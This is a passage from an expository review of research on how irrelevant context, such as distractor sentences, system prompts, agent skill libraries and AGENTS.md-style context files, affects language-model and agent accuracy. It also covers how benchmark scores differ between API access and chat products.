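Developers who can't change the model can change the prompt, most simply by adding a sentence. In 2023, Shi and colleagues tried "Feel free to ignore irrelevant conditions in the problem description." According to *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (Wu, Shen and Jiang, 2024), this did not work well because the model still had to work out which conditions were irrelevant.

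Their own method, which is also history now, names them. In one problem, Steve is 5'6" and grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the question is how tall Steve is in inches. The method has three steps:

1. A small language model measures how similar each statement is to the question and to the other statements, and flags those with low similarity.
2. The main model answers whether each flagged statement is relevant.
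3. Those answers go at the top of the prompt, with an instruction to ignore whatever is irrelevant.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo and ordinary worked examples, this method raised accuracy by 5.1 and 7.8 points on two sets of GSM-IC problems. But it also added 6.0 points on GSM8K and 9.2 on MATH, which have no deliberately added distractors. Much of the gain may therefore have come from making the model examine the problem before solving it. The method also requires an extra query for each flagged statement.

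### Filtering the prompt first

A filter prevents interference by removing irrelevant text before the model reads it, but it can also remove useful text. In the problem about Steve, the similarity measure flagged the sentence about Mary, but also the one about Steve growing 6 inches, which is needed for the solution. Wu and colleagues' second step is meant to catch such mistakes.

This risk is greater with system prompts. A filter that looks for similarity to the clip question would correctly drop the refund rule, but it would probably also drop the greeting rule and might drop the one about dozens, even though both apply.

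A filter that removes irrelevant text can also remove relevant text, and the loss can cancel the gain. In the invented example with separate relevant and irrelevant texts, relevant text raised the score by four points and irrelevant text lowered it by one. If a developer's prompts contained both, and the effects simply added up, a filter that removed all the irrelevant text would gain one point, but it would lose that point if it also removed a quarter of the relevant text. Anyone testing a filter therefore needs both questions where the added text helps and questions where it doesn't.

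The model itself may be a poor judge of what to remove. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes a test that removes one word at a time from the prompt and measures how much the probability of the model's original response changes. The test also asks the model whether removing each word would make a difference, to find words that affect the response even though the model answers that they don't. A model filtering its own prompt could leave such words in place.

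### Training on mixed context

Training can teach a model to use added text when it helps and to ignore it otherwise. Schumacher, Haji and colleagues (2024), in *Context Matters*, trained small models on questions about dated events, such as which college's freshmen won a rowing cup in 2001. Each version saw a different kind of context in training. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, an older model:

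| Context in training | Tested with none | Tested with relevant | Tested with irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 18.9% | 64.4% | 16.0% |
| Relevant only | 21.6% | 80.7% | 1.3% |
| Irrelevant only | 23.9% | 19.5% | 24.0% |
| Mixed | 24.0% | 79.7% | 23.0% |

Training only on relevant context made the model rely on whatever text it was given, so irrelevant text almost always led to a wrong answer. Training only on irrelevant context made the model ignore even passages that contained the answer. Training on the mixture, which also included questions with no context and passages with false dates, kept nearly all of the benefit of relevant text and nearly removed the harm from irrelevant text. When the context was relevant, the model trained on the mixture scored one point lower than the model trained only on relevant context.

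The test used the same kind of irrelevant text as the training, so the result may not carry over to other kinds. For example, Rodionov and colleagues' small model still lost accuracy after a long conversation, even though its training had included irrelevant text. Also, most developers who write system prompts can't retrain the model they use.

### Reasoning before answering

Turning on reasoning is the easiest remedy to apply to a current model, because it usually takes only a change of setting. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reasoning greatly reduced instability but did not remove it, and it helped less on SimpleQA than on MMLU-Pro. The errors that pseudo-words caused in GPT-5.4 with reasoning off fit that pattern. On questions where accuracy fell by more than 20 points, 62% of the new errors on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes, while 96% of those on SimpleQA were wrong facts, which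 reasoning is less likely to correct.

Reasoning takes extra time and tokens on every question, including those the model would have answered correctly without it. Irrelevant text can also weaken the reasoning, as when text from Shakespeare led the models tested by Rodionov and colleagues to check their answers less. It is therefore worth leaving out text the task doesn't need, even with a reasoning model.

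## Irrelevant instructions in agents: skills and context files

Unneeded text is harder to leave out of an agent's context, because the developer doesn't know which instructions the next task will require. A common solution is to keep instructions in separate files and let the agent open the ones it needs. The model then has to judge which files are relevant while doing the task.

### Two kinds of instruction file

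A program called a harness runs the tools an agent requests and assembles its prompt. A skill, the kind of reusable guidance that Huang tested on data-science tasks, is usually a folder built around a file named SKILL.md. The file contains the skill's name, a short description of when to use it, and a body with steps, examples and checks. The agent starts with only the names and descriptions in its prompt and opens a skill's body if the skill looks useful. The developer in the customer-service example could split the page of rules into skills for refunds, deliveries and complaints. The agent would then need the refund skill for a customer who wants 60 dollars back, and none of the skills for someone who asks about Natalia's clips.

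A context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds instructions for one software project, including how its folders are arranged, which command runs the tests and what style the code should follow. The agent reads it at the start of every task. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that over 60,000 public code repositories have such a file.

Context files and skill libraries are both mixed context. A rule about database changes in a context file matters for some tasks but not others, and a library of 100 skills may hold two or three that a given task needs. An irrelevant skill can do harm when its description keeps the agent from opening the right skill, or when the agent opens the irrelevant skill and follows it.

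### Right skills and similar wrong ones

*Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (Guo, Sui and colleagues, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) studied what happens once a skill is in the prompt, without letting the model choose the skill. The researchers ran 199 tasks in math, logic and medical calculation with no skill, with the right skill, and with a similar wrong one. The wrong skill was the top keyword-search result after the right one was excluded.

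| Skill in the prompt | Success | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Same result, higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | | | |
| Right skill | 83.4% | 13 tasks | 9 tasks | 142 tasks |
| Similar wrong skill | 78.4% | 6 tasks | 12 tasks | 169 tasks |

The wrong skill lowered success by 3.0 points, but the drop is not statistically significant (the 95% interval runs from a loss of 7.0 to a gain of 1.0). The researchers reran the 12 tasks that had gone from right to wrong, twice more with the skill and twice without. Only six still did worse with the skill, so some of the original flips were probably noise. Most often, the wrong skill changed only the cost.

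Agents usually have to find a skill before they can use it. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) made the search progressively harder on 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark with skills written for each task. These skills are unusually helpful. For a task about finding days of flooding, they supply the data source, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days.

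| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right skills, with an order to open them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Right skills, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches 34,000 skills, right ones included | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches 34,000 skills, right ones removed | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

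With no tailored skills in the pool, Claude still scored 3.0 points above its no-skill baseline, while Kimi scored 2.0 points below its own and Qwen 0.8 below. The researchers conclude that stronger models are better at ignoring unsuitable skills. The evidence is thin, because each score comes from 252 runs and the differences amount to about eight, five and two runs. Claude also opened a skill in only 16% of its runs here, compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen, so it may have done better because it read fewer unsuitable skills rather than because it was better at ignoring them.

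Claude lost more when the right skills were available but had company. Adding distractors to bring the total to five skills lowered its success from 51.2% to 43.5%, and the share of runs in which it opened all the right skills fell from 49% to 31%. (Qwen's success rose slightly, from 31.6% to 33.7%.)

### Missed instructions in a growing library

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, studied this loss on a larger scale. They kept the SkillsBench tasks and their right skills fixed and added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills. These are averages for three open models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5:

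| Irrelevant skills added | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills opened per run | 1.72 | 1.54 | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| Runs that opened no skill | 9.2% | 13.0% | 27.9% | 50.8% |
| Share of the right skills opened | 73.5% | 67.8% | 52.9% | 27.6% |

Even with 1,000 distractors, the agents opened a skill that didn't belong to the task in only about 7% of runs. The harm came from missing a relevant instruction rather than being misled by an irrelevant one.

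The no-skill baseline helps to distinguish missing the right skill from following a wrong one. An agent that misses a skill has to work without it, so its success rate should fall toward the baseline but not below it, while following a wrong skill can push the rate below the baseline. In the study's main part, which had 82 tasks, the chance of solving a task in at least one of three attempts fell from 51.6% with no distractors to 38.6% with 1,000. With skills switched off, the three models averaged 29.2%.

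Missed skills alone would explain a fall of about this size. The share of right skills opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4% on these tasks. If the benefit of skills is proportional to that share, the expected success with 1,000 distractors is

29.2 + (27.4 / 73.6) × (51.6 − 29.2) ≈ 37.5%

which is close to the 38.6% observed. The proportionality is an assumption, but it leaves little for misleading skills to explain.

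The models could still recognize the right skills. GLM-5 picked 82.5% of the right ones when asked only to choose from the full list of more than 1,000, but it opened just 20.9% of them while doing the tasks. Liu, Chen and Zhang suggest that each description works like a conditional instruction to open the skill if a certain situation arises, and that a model has trouble keeping track of hundreds of these while it works.

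A longer list of skills also makes a longer prompt, so the researchers tested the effect of length separately. On ten of the tasks, they replaced the name, description and location of every irrelevant skill with placeholders of about the same length. The agents opened 73.5% of the right skills with no distractors, 63.9% with 1,000 masked ones and 18.6% with 1,000 readable ones. Length therefore accounts for 9.6 points of the 54.9-point loss, and content for the other 45.3. In a smaller test, masking only the descriptions helped about as much as masking everything.

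Telling the agent to consider its skills before starting raised the share of the right skills it opened on those ten tasks from 18.6% to only 44.6%. In one run, GLM-5 planned to open three skills for an adaptive cruise control task, but opened one and failed the task.

A separate selection step worked better. A model first chose up to five skills, and the agent started with only those in its prompt. With 1,000 distractors, this raised GLM-5's success rate from 42.7% to 58.5%. However, tasks needed 2.52 skills on average, and the selection step kept only 1.78 of them. The agent could not find the missing skills later, even if it realized it needed them.

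### Why similar skills are harder to handle

A skill about office supplies is easy to rule out for a data-science task. A skill for last year's version of the same report is not. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, measured the difference by adding 50 distractors to the right skills and asking models only to choose. They scored each choice with

F1 = 2 × right skills chosen / (all skills chosen + right skills available)

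so a model that needs two skills and chooses one of them plus a wrong one scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

| Model | 50 unrelated skills | 50 very similar skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Skills from the same field that were not close matches did moderate harm. Zhu and colleagues also ran full tasks with five distractors, three similar to the right skills. Success rates fell for six of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which dropped from 88% to 80%. That was still far above the 18% it scored with no skills, but the researchers had chosen tasks that models mostly fail without a skill.

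Worse selection doesn't always mean worse results. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, gave agents libraries of 5 to 100 SkillsBench skills and varied how similar the distractors were. With 100 skills:

| Distractors | Chosen skills that were right, when only choosing | Success on the full task |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 43.7% | 39.6% |
| Random | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Dissimilar | 77.8% | 36.4% |

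Similar distractors made the right skill harder to choose but did not consistently lower success. Library size also had little effect on success, which averaged 36.4% with 5 skills and 39.3% with 100, even though the share of opened skills that belonged to the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a related skill can supply part of what the right one would have. Or these agents may have gained little from any skill, since Claude Opus 4.6 reached 35.4% on SkillsBench without any. That comparison is weak evidence because the models and tasks were not identical.

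Once an agent opens a similar skill, it may copy details that don't fit. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed with one skill but passed with no skill or a different one. They traced 125 such failures to these causes:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| A required part of the task was wrong, missing or never finished | 86 |
| The result went in the wrong place | 24 |
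| The agent's software setup differed from the one used for testing | 13 |
| The skill did not apply to the task at all | 2 |

One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, the agent divided net exports by GDP but did not multiply by 100, so every value was 100 times too small. Another task required a document-search program's settings, including the choice of model, to be adjustable. The skill's example made only the search settings adjustable, and the agent left out the model setting.

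The last row can't show that unrelated skills are harmless. The researchers searched for skills with descriptions similar to the original ones, and the agent could leave a skill unopened, so few unrelated skills had a chance to cause a failure. Also, 87 of the 125 failures come from comparisons with another skill. In those cases, the first skill may just have been less useful, and the agent might have failed without it too.

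Still, the examples suggest why similar skills cause problems. An agent is more likely to use a skill that closely matches the task, just as a model is more likely to use a retrieved passage that is near the topic. The agent can usually rule out an unrelated skill from its description, but to reject a similar one, it has to notice that the details don't fit even though the description does.

### Context files that load every time

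An agent can't miss a context file by failing to open it, because the harness puts it in the prompt. In February 2026, Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether these files help. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written context files. Four agents attempted each task without a file and with one that a model had generated. On the new tasks, they also tried the developers' own file. These are the averages for the new tasks:

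| Context file | Change in success | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31.2 | $0.46 |
| Generated by a model | −2% | 35.2 | $0.56 |
| Written by developers | +2.4% | 34.6 | $0.55 |

Neither change in success is statistically significant (*p* = 0.37 and 0.21). The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (*p* = 0.038). On SWE-bench, generated files lowered success by only 0.5% but raised the cost by 20%.

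The agents did follow the instructions in the context files. They used a package manager called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a context file they also ran more tests, searched more and read more files, and GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens. The extra cost came largely from following instructions that did not change whether the code passed. Most context files also described the project's organization, but this did not help agents reach the right files sooner.

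Some of those instructions may still have been worth following. The benchmark checks only whether the code passes its tests, so following a project's style rules doesn't raise the score.

Letting the agent open only the parts of a context file it needs might help if the problem is that the whole file loads every time. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested this in July on three projects, comparing no context file, the whole file in every prompt, and separate pages that the agent could open when needed.

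| Agent | No context | Always on | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6), 15 tasks | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5), 17 tasks | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Each agent tried each task three times per condition, so Claude's scores differ by a single run and Codex's by at most three. The experiment is too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri estimates that it would detect a true 30-point difference only 57% of the time. It also doesn't isolate the effect of selective loading, because in two of the three projects the separate pages contained about 10 and 18 times as many words as the original file.

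Khatri also examined failures in which the code had passed nearly all the tests. Most came from mistakes in design or detail, such as connecting a check incorrectly, rather than from lacking a fact that the context file could have supplied. Even a relevant file would therefore help little on tasks like these.

One instruction did make a visible difference. The context file for a project called opshin includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt. This fell to 2.44 with the file always on and 1.67 with selective loading, and the average time fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066 and 2,032 respectively. The result covers only five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving, but it suggests that a context file can reduce an agent's work as well as add to it.

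### Cost as an outcome

A success rate would not show the time saved on opshin, the extra spending that Gloaguen and colleagues found, or most of the overhead of a growing skill library. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the agents tested by Liu, Chen and Zhang read 1.95 million input tokens per run, four times the 485,000 they read with none.

A skill can increase an agent's token use and running time by causing unnecessary work as well as by lengthening the prompt. Dong and colleagues collected 182 cases in which the agent passed both with a skill and in a comparison run, but used more tokens and time with the skill, including more than twice as much of at least one. They attributed 46 cases mainly to the length of the skill or its reference material, and 22 to software that the agent had to install or repair. In the other 114, the agent did unnecessary work, including 67 cases of excessive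 testing and checking. An agent can spend most of its time verifying a small change if it follows a checklist suited to a large one.

Recording only successful runs also makes a skill look more useful than it is. In another part of their study, Guo and colleagues ran 240 tasks with and without the matching skill. The model succeeded on 227 tasks with the skill, but it also succeeded on 204 of those without it. It succeeded on 23 tasks only with the skill and on 7 only without it, a net gain of 16 from using the skill.

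They used these paired results to decide when to load a skill on 160 new tasks. Their program loaded a skill only if it had helped on similar earlier tasks. For comparison, they asked a model to make the same decision given only the task and the skill.

| Rule for loading the skill | Tasks with skill loaded | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 81.9% | 856 |
| A model decides | 98.8% | 91.3% | 1,812 |
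| Past results decide | 26.3% | 91.3% | 1,189 |

The last two rules have the same success rate, but compared with never loading a skill, each additional correct answer took about 10,200 tokens when the model decided whether to load one and 3,500 when the decision was based on past results. These figures exclude the work of deciding. Asking the model took another 1,901 tokens per task, more than the task itself used, while the other rule required running 12 earlier tasks per skill, each with and without the skill.

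## What benchmark scores say about deployed models, and how to report them

A developer choosing a model for a customer-service product will probably look at benchmark scores first. The product, though, will surround each question with other text. The argument for reporting scores differently has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evaluators measure a score under one prompt configuration: one template, one system prompt (or none) and one group of settings.
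2. Deployed models run under other configurations, with a lot of text that is irrelevant to any one question.
3. Such text changes answers.
4. Readers take the score to describe the product.
5. Reports should therefore state the configuration and show how much the score varies across contexts.

### How well one configuration represents the others

A headline score nearly always comes from a single configuration. Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, write down what this leaves out. If *c*(*q*, π) is the probability that a model answers question *q* correctly under configuration π, and π₀ is the benchmark's own configuration, then

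benchmark score = average of *c*(*q*, π₀) over the questions

accuracy in use = average of *c*(*q*, π) over the questions and over the configurations in use

The two are equal if the configuration makes no difference, or if gains under some configurations offset losses under others.

The wording of the template may make little difference for reasoning models on simple benchmarks. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and temperatures. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested four small reasoning models from early 2025. Moving the instruction from after the question to before it changed scores on competition math by less than 2 points. Changing the order of the options on GPQA Diamond, or the position of the correct one, usually changed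 scores by more than 5 points. A report that gives the prompt but not the option order can therefore omit the larger source of variation.

These tests changed the template without adding irrelevant text. Products clearly do add such text, and it changes some answers.

How readers interpret scores is harder to establish. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that scores appear in model releases and press coverage and influence purchases, but it did not test what readers believe. Some readers may use scores only to rank models. For them, whether the ranking stays the same matters more than whether a product matches its score.

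### The same questions through the API and the chat window

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues put the same questions to seven systems through both the API and the chat websites that ordinary users see. The systems were GPT 5.3 Instant, GPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. Each system answered every question five times through the API and five times through the website.

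The researchers tried to keep everything else the same. They submitted each question to all the systems within seconds, turned off memory and other personalization, and disabled tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's web search can't be turned off, so they told the model not to search, and gave the same instruction in the API. They converted all replies to plain text and graded them with the same program. A manual check of 1,280 results, mostly answers the program had marked wrong, agreed with the program's reading of the answer in 98.7% of cases, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the differences.

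These are averages over the seven systems. A rank correlation of 1 means the systems rank in the same order through the API and the chat window, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | What it tests | API | Chat window | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Science exam questions | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 98.7% | 97.0% | 0.07 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% | 0.11 |
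| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | Filling a blank by common sense | 93.8% | 88.5% | 0.50 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% | 0.96 |
| AITA | Avoiding sycophancy | 79.1% | 67.2% | 0.50 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert factual knowledge | 49.9% | 46.0% | 0.96 |

(AITA uses forum posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Each post has a second version with the roles reversed, and a model fails if it takes the writer's side both times.)

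All seven systems scored higher overall through the API than in the chat window, by an average of 3.4 points. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Without the sycophancy test, the average gap falls to about 2.4 points. On that test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the chat window. Some scores were higher in the chat window, including GPT 5.3 Instant's score on HellaSwag, by about 3 points.

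To estimate the average gap, the researchers fitted the model

*y* = β₀ + β₁*x* + *g*ⱼ + *h*ⱼ*x* + *u*ₖ + *v*ₗ

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *x* is 1 for the API and 0 for the chat window. The terms *g*ⱼ, *u*ₖ and *v*ₗ account for differences in benchmark difficulty, system ability and question difficulty. The term *h*ⱼ lets each benchmark have its own gap. The average gap is β₁, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6 points. A second method, which resampled only the questions, gave 3.2 points and a narrower interval, from 2.8 to 3.6. The first interval is wider because it treats the nine benchmarks as a sample of all the benchmarks the researchers might have used. The average gap on these nine is therefore fairly certain, but the gap on a tenth could be quite different.

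The rank correlations averaged only 0.52. On WinoGrande, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5 points through the API, but Haiku was slightly ahead in the chat window. Noise probably explains some of the low correlations. The seven API scores on GSM8K were between 97.9% and 99.1%, a range of about three questions out of 237, so even a second set of API runs might have produced a different order. On AA-Omniscience, where the scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the order hardly changed. A reader can therefore trust an API ranking more when the scores are far apart.

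Answers were also less consistent in the chat window. Two runs on the same question were either both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

The controls removed much of the irrelevant text that a real user's prompt would contain, including memories, custom instructions and tool results. The gap might be larger or smaller with that text included. Earlier conversation may not matter much for questions like these. In an extra test on BBQ, the researchers compared their main chat-window runs, which an appendix describes as one continuing session, with runs that used a fresh request for every question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 84.0% in the chat window and 83.1% with fresh requests, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9% and 93.7%.

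### How much of the gap system prompts explain

To see whether the chat websites' system prompts explained the gap, Wang and colleagues took system prompts that had circulated publicly for five of the systems and added them to the API requests. The circulated versions may have been incomplete or out of date.

The added prompts lowered agreement between API runs from 97.2% to 95.4%, which is not significantly different from the chat window's agreement. But they hardly changed the accuracy gap between the API and the chat window. The average absolute gap over 45 pairs of system and benchmark went from 6.5 to 6.4 points, and the gap was still significant in 22 of those pairs.

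Individual scores moved a lot more than this average:

| System and benchmark | API | API with circulated prompt | Chat window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AITA | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, AITA | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% |

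Adding the circulated prompt brought GPT 5.4 Thinking's API score on AITA close to its chat-window score. But on HellaSwag, adding the prompt lowered GPT 5.3 Instant's API score by 25 points, moving it further from the chat-window score, which was already higher.

As with prediction flips, the result depends on how the average is taken. Ignoring direction, the 45 gaps listed in the paper average 3.8 points without the circulated prompts and 4.2 with them. The paper's own averages are higher, at 6.5 and 6.4, perhaps because they were taken over single runs. If gaps in opposite directions cancel, however, the API's lead shrinks from 3.4 points without the prompts to 0.5 with them. The circulated prompts lowered scores by nearly as much as the chat window did, but often for different systems and benchmarks. Added instructions, as far as outsiders could reproduce them, therefore do not explain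 most of the gap for a given system and benchmark, though the real system prompts might explain more.

Other settings did not explain the gaps either. The researchers varied the temperature and a related sampling setting for four models on BBQ and HellaSwag, and found no significant change in accuracy. Varying the reasoning effort made a significant difference in one of eight tests. They did not test these settings on AITA or WinoGrande, where the gaps were largest.

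The chat websites may also run different versions of the models. Developers don't generally reveal which version produces a given reply, so the researchers matched each product with the closest model in the API. When both were tested through the API, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning off had an average absolute difference of 4.5 points. A version mismatch could therefore cause a gap as large as the one the researchers found. The experiment is good evidence that an API score may not describe the product, but only weak evidence that added text is the reason.

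### Scoring a model under ten system prompts

Song and colleagues avoid the problem of versions by staying within the API and changing only the system prompt. In February 2026 they tested 13 models, mostly from 2025, with ten system prompts each. The benchmarks were GPQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro, apparently with 100 questions from each. The prompts asked for different styles of work, such as giving only the option letter, being concise or checking the answer carefully. If *S*ₜ is a model's average score under prompt *t*, they report

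μ = (1/10) Σₜ *S*ₜ

σ = √( Σₜ (*S*ₜ − μ)² / 9 )

The first figure is the model's average accuracy, and the second shows how much its accuracy varies between prompts. They then grade the models by σ, from AAA for the steadiest quarter to BBB for the least steady:

| Model | μ | σ | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 81.9% | 1.24 | AAA |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.1% | 0.72 | AAA |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.3% | 2.63 | BBB |
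| GLM-4.5 | 66.8% | 1.51 | AA |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.2% | 2.04 | A |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GLM-4.5 have almost the same average, but Flash-Lite's scores vary more across prompts. On MMLU-Pro it scored between 71% and 77% with eight of the ten prompts, and 51% and 45% with the other two. A developer who chose one of those two would get much worse performance than the average suggests. The choice of prompt can also change which model looks best. Seed-1.6 has the highest average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it with two of the ten prompts.

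The grades are less useful. Song and colleagues do not report how much a score varies between runs of the same prompt. If two identical runs disagreed on 10% of 300 questions, chance alone would produce a σ of about √(0.05/300), or 1.3 points, which is also the boundary between AAA and AA. Flash-Lite's two low scores are much too far from the others for chance to explain, but the difference between an AAA and an AA model may be only noise. The grades are also relative, so a quarter of the models will always receive BBB, however steady they are.

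All ten prompts concern the task, so the study tests different ways of giving relevant instructions. Song and colleagues' calculation would also work unchanged with ten pages of refund and delivery rules, which would test the effect of irrelevant instructions.

### A fine-tuned model that scored 0% and 73%

A benchmark's configuration can also make a model look worse than it is in its product. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, describe a system at PayPal that recommends one of five actions for a planned product or policy change: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B for this work. It got 0% of the test cases right with a generic prompt and 73% with the prompt used in the product.

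The scores represent 0 and 8 correct answers out of only 11 cases. The failures were mainly in format. With the generic prompt, the models tested gave answers such as "delay_release", which was not one of the five permitted actions. Fine-tuning had tied the model's output closely to the wording of the product's prompt. An evaluator who used only the generic prompt would have rejected a model that worked fairly well in the product.

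A larger test used 50 real decisions with known outcomes. It compared the product's prompt with a version that also defined the five actions and discouraged hedging:

| Model | Product's prompt | With definitions added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | 62% | 78% |

When all four models received the product's prompt, the fine-tuned model was significantly better than the other three. Once the prompt defined the actions, the fine-tuned model no longer differed significantly from any of the others. The first comparison had mostly measured whether a model already knew what the five action words meant. Giving every model the same prompt does not make a comparison fair if the prompt leaves out something that only one of them has learned.

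The definitions are relevant context by the removal test, so this case doesn't measure harm from irrelevant text. The test was also small and covered one unusual task, and the researchers labeled the outcomes with help from Claude Opus 4.8. But the three general-purpose models gained 24 to 34 points, much more than most effects of irrelevant text on models of this quality, so a spread of scores across contexts should include relevant context.

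### One line in Claude Code's system prompt

Developers can test their real system prompts, but outsiders usually can't. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, gives a rare public account of a prompt change that made a product worse. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write long replies, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail.

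Anthropic found no loss in several weeks of internal testing and released the change on April 16. By then, users were complaining about the quality of Claude Code. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the added line out on April 20.

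The limit didn't change which code was correct, but it still lowered a coding score. The API was unaffected, so anyone benchmarking the models there would have seen no change while the product got worse.

The case is limited evidence. Anthropic gives no interval for the 3% drop, mentions it for only one evaluation, and says the line lowered quality in combination with other prompt changes. Anthropic had also lowered the default reasoning effort in March, and a bug had been deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Both contributed to the complaints, so the added line may account for only a small part of what users noticed.

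Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model every time it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues to test the effect of individual lines. The first round of tests missed the problem, so a developer who checks a new system prompt on only one or two benchmarks could easily miss a similar one.

### A common prompt makes models comparable

The best reason to keep testing with a bare prompt is that everyone can use the same one. If one company tests its model with a carefully written system prompt and another doesn't, the difference in their scores could come from the prompts. Epoch AI warns that customizing the software around a model can also turn into optimizing for the benchmark, as happens when researchers search for the system prompt that gives the highest score.

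This is a good reason to keep the bare score as a baseline, but that score doesn't describe any product. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends choosing the setup to fit the claim. To compare two systems, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use a shared setup, or several standard ones chosen in advance. To show what one system can do, they should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably choose. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for agents, whose scores depend more on the surrounding software than scores on simple questions do. Changing that software alone moved scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

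A developer choosing a model for customer service needs to know how each candidate performs with the company's own rules in the prompt. Testing every candidate with the same page of rules makes the comparison fair and realistic.

### System prompts are secret and change often

An outside evaluator usually can't obtain a product's full system prompt, and a test of today's prompt may be out of date next month. Anthropic's word limit was in use for only four days. Willison reported later in 2026 that Claude Code's system prompt had recently shrunk by 80%.

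Outsiders can't publish a secret prompt, but its developer can still publish scores measured with it, along with its length, the kinds of rules it contains and a version number. Outsiders can also test the product through its chat window. Wang and colleagues did this and released their software, but the method is slow. At their maximum rate of 150 questions every three hours, one pass through their 1,458 prompts takes about 29 hours. Some companies' terms of use may also forbid automated testing.

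Frequent changes are a reason to date the result and repeat the test after a major revision. Evaluators already publish scores for API models, which also change.

### Testing many contexts is expensive

Running a 500-question benchmark once takes 500 answers. Running it five times with each of four added contexts, and five times without any, takes 12,500. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with pseudo-words took many times more.

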